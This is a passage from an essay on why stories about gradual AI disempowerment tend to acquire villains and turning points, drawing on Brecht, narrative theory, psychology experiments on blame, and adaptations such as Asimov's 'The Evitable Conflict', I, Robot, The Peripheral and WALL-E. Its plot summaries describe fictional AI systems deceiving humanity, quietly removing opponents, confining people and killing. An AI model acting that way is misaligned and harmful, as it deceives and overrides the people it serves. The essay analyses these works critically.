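The clerk's story is slow as well as leaderless. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), by the literary scholar Rob Nixon, describes harm that spreads so gradually, and over so wide an area, that people seldom think of it as violence. His examples include poisoned land, deforestation and the long aftermath of wars. Journalists and novelists find sudden events, such as explosions, easier to write about. Many of Nixon's cases have a known culprit, often an oil or chemical company, and the delay helps the culprit escape attention.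 Slowness is therefore a separate difficulty from the lack of a villain, and a writer dramatizing gradual disempowerment faces both.

Slow change is hard to dramatize because it has no obvious turning point. Suppose people make all the decisions in some field, and their share then shrinks by a twentieth each year. After 14 years they make just under half of the decisions, and after 45 years about a tenth. A screenwriter could treat the day the share drops below half as the day people lost control. But that day would be much like the days before it, and the characters would have no reason to notice it.

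People living through such a process might even be celebrating. McAllister quotes the critic Timothy Clark, who describes environmental change as a vague border where things that were once clearly good start to do harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from AI, whose early effects may look like good news. A truthful scene from those years would show a customer delighted that her claim was paid so quickly.

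Filmmakers often cut across long periods. McAllister's example is Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), which sets the early history of the Earth to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. The host promises "a coldly accurate reproduction" of what science thinks happened. Creatures float in the primordial soup, and after a cut there are fish. An animal crawls onto land, and after another cut a dinosaur wades through a swamp. The audience understands that one became the other, but the film doesn't show how. A director could treat the insurance office the same way, showing it full of clerks and then empty. Viewers would immediately understand what had changed, but many would probably assume that somebody had fired everyone.

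### Brecht and the price of wheat

The German playwright Bertolt Brecht ran into these problems in 1926, when he tried to put a commodity market on stage. Burnett's *Commodity Theater* describes how Brecht and his collaborator Elisabeth Hauptmann planned a play called *Wheat*, taking the idea from *The Pit*, Frank Norris's novel about the Chicago wheat exchange. They meant to drop the novel's central love story and follow characters on different sides of the market, to show how one market could produce both fortunes and famines. Both wrote to family in America for books on commodity trading, Hauptmann collected newspaper articles, and Brecht went to Vienna to question an expert.

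He never finished the play and started reading Marx instead. He later said that the way the world distributed its grain was "absolutely incomprehensible", and that the market was a swamp to everyone except a few speculators.

This may support Abbott less than it seems to, because Brecht said that he couldn't understand the market, not that he understood it but couldn't turn it into scenes. Once Marx had given him an explanation that satisfied him, he went back to writing about markets. Some processes may seem impossible to tell as stories only because the writer doesn't yet know how they work. But that can't be the whole trouble with AI if even LessWrong's well-informed writers have produced few stories of drift.

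Brecht next helped the director Erwin Piscator stage *Konjunktur* ("Boom"), a play by Leo Lania about three oil companies competing for a stretch of the Albanian coast. In a March 1929 essay, titled *On form and subject-matter* in English, he argued that oil had created new relationships between people and that a new subject of this sort needed a new kind of drama. Burnett quotes his best-known line as "Petroleum balks at the five-act form". The five-act form is the traditional plan in which a play builds to a climax and then resolves it.

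Brecht's reasons resemble Abbott's, though he wrote nearly eighty years earlier. He argued that modern catastrophes move in cycles, not in a straight line, and that fate is no longer a single power but a set of opposing forces, each divided within itself. The "heroes" change from one phase to the next and are interchangeable. If a play would go much the same way with a different oil executive in the part, then, by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the executive's character isn't the main cause of what happens. Unlike Abbott, who blames narrative itself, Brecht blamed the five-act form and set about replacing it.

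Brecht made one attempt in *Saint Joan of the Stockyards*, which he wrote over roughly the next two years. The play follows the Chicago meatpacking industry through a glut, layoffs, speculation and a crash. Joan Dark, who works for a religious charity, tries to find out who is responsible for the workers' misery, and her search leads to the meat magnate Pierpont Mauler. Mauler is a hypocrite who corners the market, so the play still has a villain, but the business cycle sets the order of events, which was Brecht's innovation.

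Brecht had a political reason to keep somebody like Mauler. A play in which nobody is to blame can be accurate about the market and still be very convenient for the people who own it. An essay on Brecht in New Left Review opens with a passage from the play that begins "No one's to blame for crises!", describes the laws of economics as changeless, and compares crises to natural disasters. Brecht distrusted that sort of talk. In the prologue to *The Exception and the Rule*, from 1930, he asks the audience to discover that what happens all the time isn't natural, because to call it natural is to treat it as unchangeable. Rohin Shah had a similar worry about calling AI risks structural.

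Brecht found a neater solution in *Kuhle Wampe*, a film about unemployed workers in Berlin whose script he worked on. In the last scene, as Burnett describes it, a passenger on a train reads out a newspaper report that Brazil has burned 24 million pounds of coffee. The other passengers start arguing. One explains how to make coffee properly, and another proposes plantations in southern Germany. A businessman and some young Communists quarrel about whether anything could be different. The world market never appears, but the audience sees how people explain it and what each of them stands to gain from their explanation. A writer could handle the empty insurance office the same way, by having its former customers argue about it on a bus.

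Burnett also quotes a working rule of Brecht's that suits this kind of scene. Brecht told himself to look for situations in which somebody would actually make a given statement, and to ask who would make it and for what purpose. For example, "the software makes fewer mistakes than we do" means something different when a salesman says it than when a tired clerk who wants to go home says it.

### Can stories change their scale?

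Herman accepts that stories work best at human scale, but he thinks writers can stretch them beyond it. His 2018 argument, as McAllister summarizes it, depends on how we understand the word "species". Someone who thinks of a species as one fixed thing in nature will tend to tell its history as a single line, with the species as the hero. Herman prefers to treat "species" as a useful name for several overlapping groupings, which lets a writer move between the animal and the lineage without pretending that the lineage is a person.

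He also lists techniques that help, including rearranging time, allegory and imagining how events could have gone differently. The last suits AI drift particularly well. A novelist could tell the insurance story twice, once with an obedient clerk and once with a stubborn one who insists on checking every claim. In the second version, her company loses customers to its rival and closes her department two years later. Neither version fills Abbott's blank, since neither follows every firm in the industry. But together they show the reader that the outcome didn't depend on the clerk, which adding a villain would obscure.

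McAllister doesn't dispute that emergence may be impossible to narrate as such, but he points out that people tell stories about it anyway. He thinks critics should ask who is telling a particular story, to whom and for what purpose. He borrows a distinction from the narrative theorist James Phelan, who holds that in narrative somebody tells somebody else that something happened, and in lyric that something *is*. A story of emergence can combine the two, so that something happened because one thing is the case, and another, and another. For example, the insurer refused a claim because the software recommended it, and the backlog was long, and the rival paid within a day, and the regulator used the same software. A reader can follow that sentence easily, but a whole novel written this way would need something else to hold the reader's interest.

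One of McAllister's examples is Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which places human history within a much longer span of time. It is an odd film to cite against Abbott, because the part most people remember is a computer murdering astronauts, and because a black monolith appears to guide human evolution, which comes very close to a narrative of centralized control.

Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990) is mixed in a similar way. *Emergent Emergencies* presents it as a thought experiment about people who think they can control a complex system, and argues that novels can do things narrative thinking can't, because they also contain non-narrative material. For instance, Crichton prints the park's computer tables, so a reader can see the failure in the figures. The computers stop counting once they have found the expected number of dinosaurs, so the staff don't realize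 that the animals are breeding. But Crichton also has a greedy programmer switch off the security systems to steal embryos, and *Emergent Emergencies* finds that the tidy ending weakens the novel's point.

McAllister's emphasis on purpose helps show when adding a villain matters. A filmmaker may lose little by adding a murderous computer if the aim is only to make people take AI seriously. But if the filmmaker wants viewers to understand why replacing an executive wouldn't help, he or she can't blame everything on the executive.

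Abbott's argument, then, seems to describe a strong tendency rather than prove an impossibility. Part of its apparent strength comes from his definition of emergence, which Raipola reports as a kind of causality that can't readily be put into narrative form. Under that definition, no successful story can count against him, because a process that somebody managed to narrate would not count as emergence. The definition leaves open how much of AI drift is emergent, and a good part of that drift consists of people making choices for reasons they could explain.

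Vonnegut wrote *Player Piano* with no villain and no deciding event. If Abbott is right, Vonnegut couldn't show every small decision adding up to the final result, but few readers would demand that of a novel, and historical novelists don't show every cause of a war either.

The leader bird, the pacemaker cell and Bierce's deity show that people sometimes invent somebody in charge. But Abbott and his followers picked these examples because they illustrate the habit, so they can't show how common it is or how far it explains the shortage of stories about AI risks without a villain. Psychologists have better evidence on how readily people perceive intention, because they have tested it in experiments.

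## Why do people look for a culprit and a turning point?

In the best-known of these experiments, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of moving cardboard shapes. In about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The two triangles collide several times. The disc enters the rectangle, the large triangle follows, and the disc gets away. Later the large triangle stays shut inside while the other two circle outside. It comes out and follows them twice around the rectangle until they leave, then breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own summary because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

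### What viewers saw in three shapes

They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. The exception wrote about rectangles and corners, but near the end even she called the large triangle "he". Nineteen women told a connected story, and one of those called the large triangle "the villain". So nearly everyone saw somebody acting, but many didn't turn it into a plot.

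In all 33 reports about living beings, the shapes move the door and the door never moves the shapes. The researchers had moved everything by hand between exposures. Viewers saw the characters as the causes and the setting as something for the characters to use. In the story of the insurance clerk, the rival that pays claims within a day is part of the setting, and it causes most of the change.

Heider and Simmel then told another 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and asked what kind of person each shape was. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle with at least one word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". This shows how closely people agree about a character once they see one, but not how readily they see persons in shapes, since the students had been told to do so.

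These students also had to explain why the triangles fought. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Eleven attributed the fight only to the large triangle's personality, and the other 25 attributed it at least partly to the situation. Two wrote that the small triangle and the disc had teased the large one, and another wrote that an angry mother was punishing two children for coming home late. Almost all of them still described the large triangle as a bully, even those who thought it had been provoked. Heider and Simmel suspected that this was because the large triangle keeps hitting the small one until it is motionless against the wall.

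People watching a film about a technology executive can understand that competition pushed him toward a bad decision and still come away thinking mainly about what sort of person he is.

Another 44 students saw the film backwards and answered questions that again called the shapes persons. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner who escapes his executioner. In another, it is a father whose wife attacks him during an argument about their child. A third student saw Man troubled by Woman and Evil, with the rectangle as a cell representing Fate. The large triangle, the bully of the forward version, had become a victim, so viewers were responding to the order of the movements and not simply blaming the largest shape.

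Heider had chosen that order with a bully in mind. In his 1983 autobiography, quoted in The Psychologist, he recalled thinking of the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends, and of the large triangle as a bully who intrudes on them. The 1944 paper doesn't mention this. His viewers therefore agreed partly because he was good at conveying a character with cardboard shapes.

Later work supports the original result but doesn't fully remove this problem. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) had people rate the shapes in the same film on sets of adjectives, and the ratings supported the earlier descriptions. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers have kept using the original film. Its 66 participants watched 32 new animations, but the researchers had designed those to depict social plots too.

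The experiments are weaker support for Abbott's narrative of centralized control than they seem, because Heider had planned the bully his viewers saw, whereas people who saw a leader in a flock of birds had imagined one. A closer test would show viewers shapes that follow simple rules, with no plot behind them, and count how many still saw somebody in charge.

### Does harm look larger when somebody meant it?

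Seeing a culprit also seems to make the damage look worse. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, gave 80 people a story about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. People who thought he had meant it rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

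That result alone doesn't prove an error. Employees whose boss deliberately cuts their pay might reasonably feel humiliated or fear that he will do it again, and a careful reader could count those feelings as extra harm.

That defense is harder to make for another of their experiments, because the right answer was a sum of money. Fifty-five people read about a town with a water shortage and then saw the resulting losses in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. On average, those who believed nobody had intended the shortage guessed $2,753, while those who believed a man had deliberately diverted the water guessed $5,120, 79% too high.

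The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people kept overestimating the harm even when they were paid for accuracy, and even when they had a separate space for punitive damages, the extra money a court can award to punish somebody. The separate space weakens the explanation that they inflated their estimates for lack of another way to express anger. Ames and Fiske think people who see a deliberate harm want to build a case against whoever did it, and exaggerate the damage in the process.

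The two accounts of the experiment conflict over what participants compared the deliberate act with. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compares harm that has a culprit with harm that has none, which is close to the difference between a takeover and a diffuse structural risk. If it was an accident, somebody was still at fault in both versions, so the result is weaker evidence about harm that nobody in particular causes.

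Two later studies had similar results, although neither repeated the original experiments. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated harmful acts from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones. The two sets of harms covered the same range of severity but weren't identical, so differences between the cases could explain some of the gap.

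The judges and attorneys rated intentional harms about the same as the untrained group did, but rated accidental harms lower. The gap between the two kinds of harm was therefore wider among the professionals, although one might expect legal professionals to be better at separating damage from guilt.

*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* asked Black and White participants to judge the harm of borrowing from another group's culture. The average rating was 4.49 when the borrower had bad intentions and 2.32 when the intentions were good. In a control condition it was 2.99, much closer to the rating for good intentions. If people judge AI in a similar way, they might give a fairly low rating to a harm when they are told nothing about anyone's motives. But cultural borrowing is a special case, since the borrower's intentions may be part of the offense.

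Intention can also affect how people see the victim. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard University and the University of Pennsylvania in which people read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Readers credited Ann with more mental capacity when a nurse cut off her food supply on purpose than when the nurse did it by accident. They responded similarly to a robot and a corpse that someone had victimized.

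Based on their results, Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers spend too much on harms that feel intentional, such as murder and terrorism, when some of the money might do more good against global warming or malnutrition. By the same reasoning, people might consider a loss of jobs or political influence less serious when competition among many firms causes it than when a scheming machine does.

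But this goes well beyond what the experiments tested. The participants judged damage that had already happened, and in the water experiment they saw every loss itemized. Someone who worries about AI has to guess what will happen and how likely it is. A person could overestimate the damage from a deliberate act and still consider the act too unlikely to worry about.

### Do people who feel powerless look for enemies?

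Gradual disempowerment is by definition a loss of control, so it matters whether losing control makes people look for somebody to blame. The anthropologist Ernest Becker suggested in 1969 that a powerful enemy can be comforting, because people can study an enemy and perhaps defeat it, but they can't do much about the countless accidents and illnesses that might harm them. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) tested Becker's idea in four studies.

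Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes an experiment with University of Kansas students during the 2008 presidential campaign. Half the students considered how much control they had over serious matters, such as catching a disease or finding work in a bad economy. The others considered their control over trivial matters, such as how much television they watched. Researchers then asked the students whether opponents of their preferred candidate, Barack Obama or John McCain, were manipulating voting machines to steal the election. Those who had considered serious matters believed more strongly in the conspiracy.

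In another of the studies, some students read that the government was handling the recession well and that crime was falling, while others read that the government was failing and crime was rising. They then chose whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of various events in their lives. Those who had read about a failing government more often blamed an enemy for bad events. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people who saw society as orderly tended to respond to a loss of personal control by putting more faith in the government instead.

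In one of the remaining two studies, people who generally felt little control over their lives credited a personal enemy with more influence after being reminded of outside dangers. In the other, people whose sense of control was under threat saw less danger around them and felt more in control after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear.

If Sullivan and colleagues are right, people might not look for a culprit during the early years of AI drift. If things seemed to be going well in those years, society would seem orderly and people would be more likely to trust the system. They would be more likely to start looking for enemies once it stopped working well for them.

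However, attempts to confirm the general idea have gone badly. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) ran six online experiments and found no effect of threatened control on belief in conspiracies. Three of the experiments measured people's general belief that hidden, powerful groups direct important events, on a scale from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest).

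| How the researchers changed people's sense of control | People analyzed | Average belief, less control | Average belief, neutral | Average belief, more control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They asked people to describe an event | 272 | 3.66 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| They asked people to list ten situations | 271 | 3.96 | 3.77 | 3.94 |
| They asked people to describe an event, and left out a questionnaire about control | 195 | 3.33 | 3.19 | Not tested |

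None of these differences was statistically significant, and in the largest experiment the people with less control had the lowest score. In the last of the three experiments, the researchers left out the questionnaire because answering questions about control might itself have made people feel better, but leaving it out made no difference. In a fourth experiment, they asked about fifteen specific conspiracy theories instead of using the general scale.

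People who felt less in control tended to believe more in conspiracies, whatever the researchers had asked them to write. The correlations were about −0.24 and −0.22, so feelings of control accounted for only about 5% of the variation in belief. These correlations can't show which causes which, since believing that a secret group runs the world could also make people feel powerless.

Stojanov and colleagues also question whether the theory makes sense. Conspirators nearly always mean harm, so believing in them is an odd way to feel safer. People also have easier and more respectable ways to regain a sense of control.

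*Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven more experiments that found no effect. They covered magical thinking, conspiracies, the paranormal and, in two cases, agent detection. Agent detection is the tendency to perceive somebody acting, so it bears most directly on why people imagine a villain. The paper also repeats an earlier analysis that pooled many studies, and finds a fairly small effect and strong signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had probably published successful experiments more readily than failed ones.

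Sullivan's results could still hold. None of these later experiments repeated his, and believing in a conspiracy isn't quite the same as overrating an enemy. Researchers may also have failed to make people feel powerless. Many of them ask participants to recall an event they couldn't control, and the 2018 work casts doubt on this method. But in the first experiment in the table, people who recalled such an event reported feeling less control afterwards, and they still didn't believe more in conspiracies.

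According to *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a recent pooled analysis found that threatened control has a small effect on belief in particular conspiracies and none on general conspiracy belief. Sullivan's question about voting machines concerned a particular conspiracy, so the effect he found may be real but small. A related theory holds that support for God or the government can make up for a lack of personal control. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a list of attempts to repeat published findings, includes one failed replication of a 2008 study of this theory.

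This line of research provides the weakest support of the three on culprits. People plainly blame enemies, some more than others, but it isn't clear that making them feel powerless increases this blame.

### Why slow change is easy to miss

Heider and Simmel's students looked for a central event as well as a culprit. Their stories differed mainly in how they explained the fight between the triangles, and they interpreted the rest of the film in light of that explanation. But the film did contain a fight, so it can't show how people interpret a change that has no central event.

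A 2019 climate study by Moore and colleagues found that unusual temperatures quickly come to seem normal. A person who compares this summer with the last few, rather than with summers a century ago, may notice little even while the climate changes a great deal.

The same habit would make a steady loss of human influence look smaller as it went on. In the earlier example, people's share of decisions in a field shrinks by a twentieth each year. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone compares the present with five years earlier.

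| Years since the start | Share of decisions people make | Drop over the last five years | Drop since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23 percentage points | 23 percentage points |
| 14 | 49% | 14 percentage points | 51 percentage points |
| 45 | 10% | 3 percentage points | 90 percentage points |

By year 45 people have lost nine-tenths of their decisions, but anyone who remembers only the last five years sees a drop of three points. Somebody who thinks in proportions does slightly better, because they see a drop of about 23%. But the share falls by that proportion every five years, so year 45 looks no more alarming than year 5. The retired clerk would be best placed to notice the change, because she remembers when customers could argue with her.

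People may pay more attention when a record has only two possible values. In experiments that Liu, Dubey and colleagues published in 2025, people judged climate change more serious when they saw a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than when they saw a gradual temperature curve. Both can describe the same warming. On the curve, a slightly warmer winter is hard to tell from the one before, but it is easy to see that a lake has stopped freezing.

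This suggests that a change can seem to have a turning point because of how somebody presents it, even if the change itself wasn't sudden. A lake also has a real threshold, because ice either covers it or doesn't, whereas the halfway mark in people's share of decisions is arbitrary. A closer match to the frozen lake would be whether a customer got any claim decided by a person that year.

Neither piece of climate research was about AI, and people could respond differently to gradual changes involving AI. They feel the temperature whenever they go outside, but most of them never see who or what decides an insurance claim. If AI started deciding claims, they might not notice because they never knew how claims were decided before, rather than because they had gotten used to the change.

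### From judging harm to enjoying a story

All this research concerns what people perceive and how serious or harmful they think something is. None of the experiments measured whether audiences enjoy stories without a villain or would rather watch something else. To explain the shortage of such stories, we must also assume that people prefer stories about harms they find serious and easy to blame on somebody, and that writers or studios know this and choose accordingly.

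It is doubtful that people enjoy a story more when its threat is more serious. People know that a nuclear war is far worse than a jewel theft, but plenty of them would rather watch a film about the theft. Audiences also pay to see films about storms and earthquakes, which nobody intends. Those films do still give them a sudden event, as *WarGames* does.

Sullivan's finding that an enemy can make people feel safer comes closest to explaining why people might like a villain. But even if the finding holds up, feeling safer isn't the same as enjoying a film, and people who watch horror films presumably want to feel less safe for a while.

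Heider and Simmel's results could also support the opposite prediction. If viewers find motives in cardboard triangles, a writer may not need to supply a villain, because the audience will imagine one. People might then enjoy a film about drift but misunderstand it. For example, someone watching the insurance office empty out may enjoy hating an executive the film never shows.

A direct test would need two versions of the same short film about the office, one in which the founder of the software company planned everything and one in which nobody did. Researchers would assign viewers to a version at random, then ask how much they liked it and how serious the danger seemed. A villain might make viewers like the film more without making the danger seem more serious, or the reverse. The researchers should also ask viewers of the version without a villain who was to blame, since some of them will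 probably blame someone anyway.

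## What happens to a story of drift when it is filmed?

Film and television already offer a rougher version of that experiment. When screenwriters adapt a story in which people slowly lose control, their additions are a clue to what they think an audience needs, but not proof, because an adaptation changes many things at once.

### A conversation by the fire

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*, takes place in a united world where four Machines, one for each region, work out what every factory and farm should produce. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, is worried about some small mistakes. World Steel is overproducing, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. Nobody is suffering much. In the East, waste has grown nearly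 a hundredfold since the Machine's early years, from close to a thousandth of one percent of production to just under a tenth of one percent, but it still looks trivial.

Byerley visits the official in charge of each region, and each has a different reason not to worry. Ching, in Shanghai, admits that the Machine does nearly all of his job. He doesn't know what became of one factory building after its owner lost the plant to a competitor, only that it is now "something or other". Ngoma, in the Tropics, thinks people could manage without the Machine, only more slowly. Szegeczowska, in Geneva, finds it restful to let others run the world. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, insists that the Machine is only a tool. Nobody forced the four to give up control, and a reader can sympathize with all of them.

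Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful industrialists who dislike the Machines, is deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban the group. Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot behavior, tells him that a ban would fail because nobody can really disobey a Machine. It treats each act of disobedience as data for its next answer. If a steel director always makes 10% more than the Machine asks for, and the world needs 100 tons, the Machine can ask him for 91.

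Calvin concludes that the mistakes are deliberate. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and the Machines apply it to humanity as a whole. They calculate that losing the Machines would damage the economy more than anything else, so they are quietly moving their opponents into jobs where they can do no harm. Byerley protests that people have lost their say in their own future. Calvin answers that they never had any, because markets, climate and war always determined it. He finds this horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful. The story ends as the fire they are sitting by goes out.

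Asimov explains an economy much as Brecht did on his train, by having people argue about it. The four interviews are also one of fiction's better depictions of gradual disempowerment. But the story is only partly about drift, because the Machines have a hidden plan. Byerley blames a secret group of people, while Calvin thinks a secret group of computers is responsible. She admits that she is guessing, and her evidence is thin: the people who lost their posts belonged to the Society, and when Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation". So Asimov had already put somebody in charge of the process long before Hollywood used his title, though he left out a decisive event.

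### The film that wasn't an adaptation

The 2004 film *I, Robot* has plenty of events. Detective Del Spooner (Will Smith) investigates the death of a roboticist, and the trail leads to VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer. VIKI has extended the First Law to humanity, much as the Machines did. It orders thousands of new household robots to confine people to their homes, the robots attack those who resist, and the heroes destroy VIKI in a long fight.

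The film didn't start from Asimov, so comparing the two versions gives weaker evidence than it seems that filmmakers turn a quiet loss of control into a battle. Jeff Vintar wrote it in the mid-1990s as *Hardwired*, a murder mystery on one floor of a high-tech building where all the suspects are machines. He told its history in Screenwriters Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004). Disney bought the script in 1995, moved it to a space station, and eventually had a draft in which marines hunt a monster. Fox took it over around 1999, moved it to a city, and only then acquired the rights to Asimov's book and asked whether *Hardwired* could become *I, Robot*.

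Vintar named his heroine Susan Calvin, renamed the company, and added Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The scene in which a robot hides among identical robots came from another of Asimov's stories. SF Encyclopedia's *I, Robot* also describes the film as a rewritten robot murder mystery. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* points out that the closing credits describe the film only as "suggested" by Asimov's book.

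Nobody was adapting "The Evitable Conflict", so the film isn't evidence of what Hollywood does to that story. We can still use the film to see what happened to *Hardwired*, because Vintar's August 2002 draft, *I, ROBOT*, survives. In that draft the murderer is already a central computer, named Hector, which appears on the walls as a smiling yellow face.

The way Hector kills closely resembles a diffuse structural risk. Several robots join into one body. One holds the scientist's head, another opens his mouth, and another positions the gun. None of these actions is fatal alone, so no single robot breaks the First Law. Calvin asks how there can be a murder without a murderer, but it turns out that Hector handed out the tasks.

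Hector is also motivated by a slow change. People are wearing more and more technology, robots are starting to think like people, and Hector calculates that people and robots will have merged in about four hundred years. It kills the scientist to stop the trend, then asks Spooner who is responsible for the future if a policeman isn't. Spooner says he doesn't know. The heroes shut Hector down, and the trend presumably continues. The draft therefore contains a story of drift, but the only character who tries to stop the drift is the villain.

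Vintar also explains how the film grew. A world full of robots was bound to be expensive, and the studio always worried that the script had too much talking and too little action. A star could justify the expense. When Smith joined, Akiva Goldsman rewrote the script to suit him. The scene with the hiding robot went from about 50 robots to 1,000, and the heroes now had to save the world, not just a city. Bullard and Weiss report in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation* that the studio also wanted Hector turned into VIKI, a change that Vintar said "still breaks my heart". The film cost $120 million and took in more than $353 million.

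Money and a star made the threat much larger, but Vintar's script already had a villain when Smith joined the film.

Harlan Ellison wrote a more faithful script in 1978, and Asimov praised it, but no studio filmed it. SlashFilm's *Isaac Asimov Collaborated With A Sci-Fi Legend* reports that Ellison told several of the stories in flashback, in the manner of *Citizen Kane*, and that he remembered the script as nearly unfilmable.

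### The jackpot in four exhibits

William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral* (2014) allows a fairer comparison, because the producers of the 2022 television series did set out to adapt it. The disaster at its center resembles a diffuse structural risk, though it isn't mainly about AI. Flynne Fisher lives in a poor American town in the near future. Wilf Netherton lives in a nearly empty London some seventy years later, and the two can talk to each other. Wilf eventually tells her about the disaster that happened in between, which people in his century call the jackpot.

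Ploughshares' *Facing the Jackpot with William Gibson* quotes Gibson's explanation that the jackpot was "multicausal, with no particular beginning and no end". The climate changed, crops failed, water ran short, species died out and antibiotics stopped working, and each problem made the others worse. Over forty years, 80% of people died. Meanwhile scientists found cleaner energy and better medicines, and the rich got richer because there were fewer people to share with.

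Gibson deliberately made his apocalypse, the jackpot, gradual. In Gizmodo's *William Gibson On the Apocalypse, America, and The Peripheral’s Ending*, he observed that people imagine every apocalypse as a sudden event, as he did growing up under the threat of nuclear war. They expect to wake up and find killer plants in the street, rather than an ozone layer slightly more worn than it was the night before. He thought a slow collapse might lead people to decide either that the changes were too vast to stop or that there was still time to do something. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (18)* reports his remark that if the jackpot is going to happen, it has been happening for at least a hundred years.

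In the fourth episode of the series, Wilf and his colleague Ash take Flynne to a sort of museum, where she walks through scenes of the collapse. The Review Geek lists four of the scenes.

| In the novel | In the series |
|---|---|
| No particular beginning | A blackout across America in 2039 |
| Diseases that never quite add up to one big pandemic | A single pandemic, the "blood plague" |
| Environmental problems tangled up with all the others | An environmental catastrophe, as a separate stage |
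| Nothing that anyone could call a nuclear war | A terrorist attack that blows up a nuclear missile silo |
| No end | A last exhibit that Ash calls "the end" |

The jackpot becomes a list of four events, two of which now have culprits. Terrorists attack the silo and hackers cause the first blackout, according to The Envoy Web. The attack also involves the heroine, Flynne, personally. Screen Rant notes that the silo is near her home town, which largely explains why her timeline matters so much to people in the future. She could try to stop a nearby attack, whereas she can do little about crop failures.

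The producers understood Gibson's point. One of them, Jonathan Nolan, said in Looper's *Jonathan Nolan And Gary Carr On The Complexity And Intrigue* that the idea of many smaller events colliding, with no single cause, drew them to the book. The showrunner, Scott B. Smith, described the jackpot to GeekWire as a "multi-vector apocalypse". The dialogue keeps the idea too, with Ash telling Flynne that it all happened in stages over a long time. But the idea is hard to show on screen. A writer can describe in one sentence a crop failure that worsens a water shortage that worsens a disease. On film, each needs its own scene, and a viewer who sees those scenes in a row will naturally count them as separate disasters.

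Reviewers interpreted the episode differently. Winter Is Coming's *The Peripheral Episode 4 review* (2022) praised it for avoiding a single stereotypical apocalypse. The Cinemaholic's *The Peripheral Episode 4 Recap* acknowledged that nobody could pinpoint what started the jackpot, but described it as a series of events in quick succession. Although the environmental stage alone lasted four decades, the scene takes only a few minutes, which may explain the impression of speed. These are only two reviews, so they don't show what the audience as a whole understood.

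A third reviewer, in Telltale TV's *The Peripheral Season 1 Episode 4 Review* (2022), wanted the series to move further from the novel's approach. The reviewer complained that the rival organizations of future London weren't real enough to care about, and suggested having Flynne meet somebody from the police or learn more about the criminal oligarchs. The Research Institute already had a character to represent it, and the reviewer wanted the same for the other organizations.

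But Gibson had made concessions too. His plot begins when Flynne witnesses a murder. The murder later becomes less important, as the Portland Mercury notes, but it keeps the reader going until Wilf explains the jackpot. A Ploughshares essayist reread the novel in 2016 hoping it would help her face the future, and found that the short chapters and fast plot left no time to be sad about what people had lost. SFRA Review's *Review of The Peripheral, season 1* (2023) finds the essential structure of the story unchanged on screen. The book was already a thriller before television adapted it. Both Gibson and Asimov put the slow change into a conversation and used an investigation to hold the reader's attention.

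### What the autopilot does in *WALL-E*

Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), though not an adaptation, contains both a story of drift and a story with an opponent, and the two are fairly easy to separate.

The story begins with drift. A company called Buy n Large sells people everything they want until garbage covers the Earth, and they leave on a luxury spaceship while robots clean up. Seven centuries later their descendants are still aboard, lying in floating chairs, watching screens and drinking their meals, and they have nearly forgotten how to walk. Nobody planned this, and the machines only made people comfortable, as they were meant to.

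The conflict starts when a robot brings aboard a living plant, proof that people can go home. The ship's autopilot tries to get rid of the plant. Long ago the head of Buy n Large decided that the Earth was beyond saving and secretly ordered the autopilots never to return, and this one is still obeying him. In the climax the captain struggles out of his chair, stands up and switches the autopilot off.

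Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thought experiment works well here. Without the autopilot, the captain would put the plant in the ship's detector, the ship would fly home and the film would be an hour shorter, but the passengers would be just as helpless. The autopilot therefore causes most of the plot but hardly any of the passengers' dependence. Defeating it also lets the captain win in one moment, although his real problem is that nobody aboard knows how to grow food. The filmmakers deal with that problem mostly in the closing credits, where a series of pictures shows people and robots slowly learning to farm, fish and build.

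The fight with the autopilot in *WALL-E* supports the film's theme. The captain has to stand up to reach the switch, which shows what the passengers have lost. A film in which people gradually decide to exercise might be more accurate, but it probably wouldn't hold children's attention.

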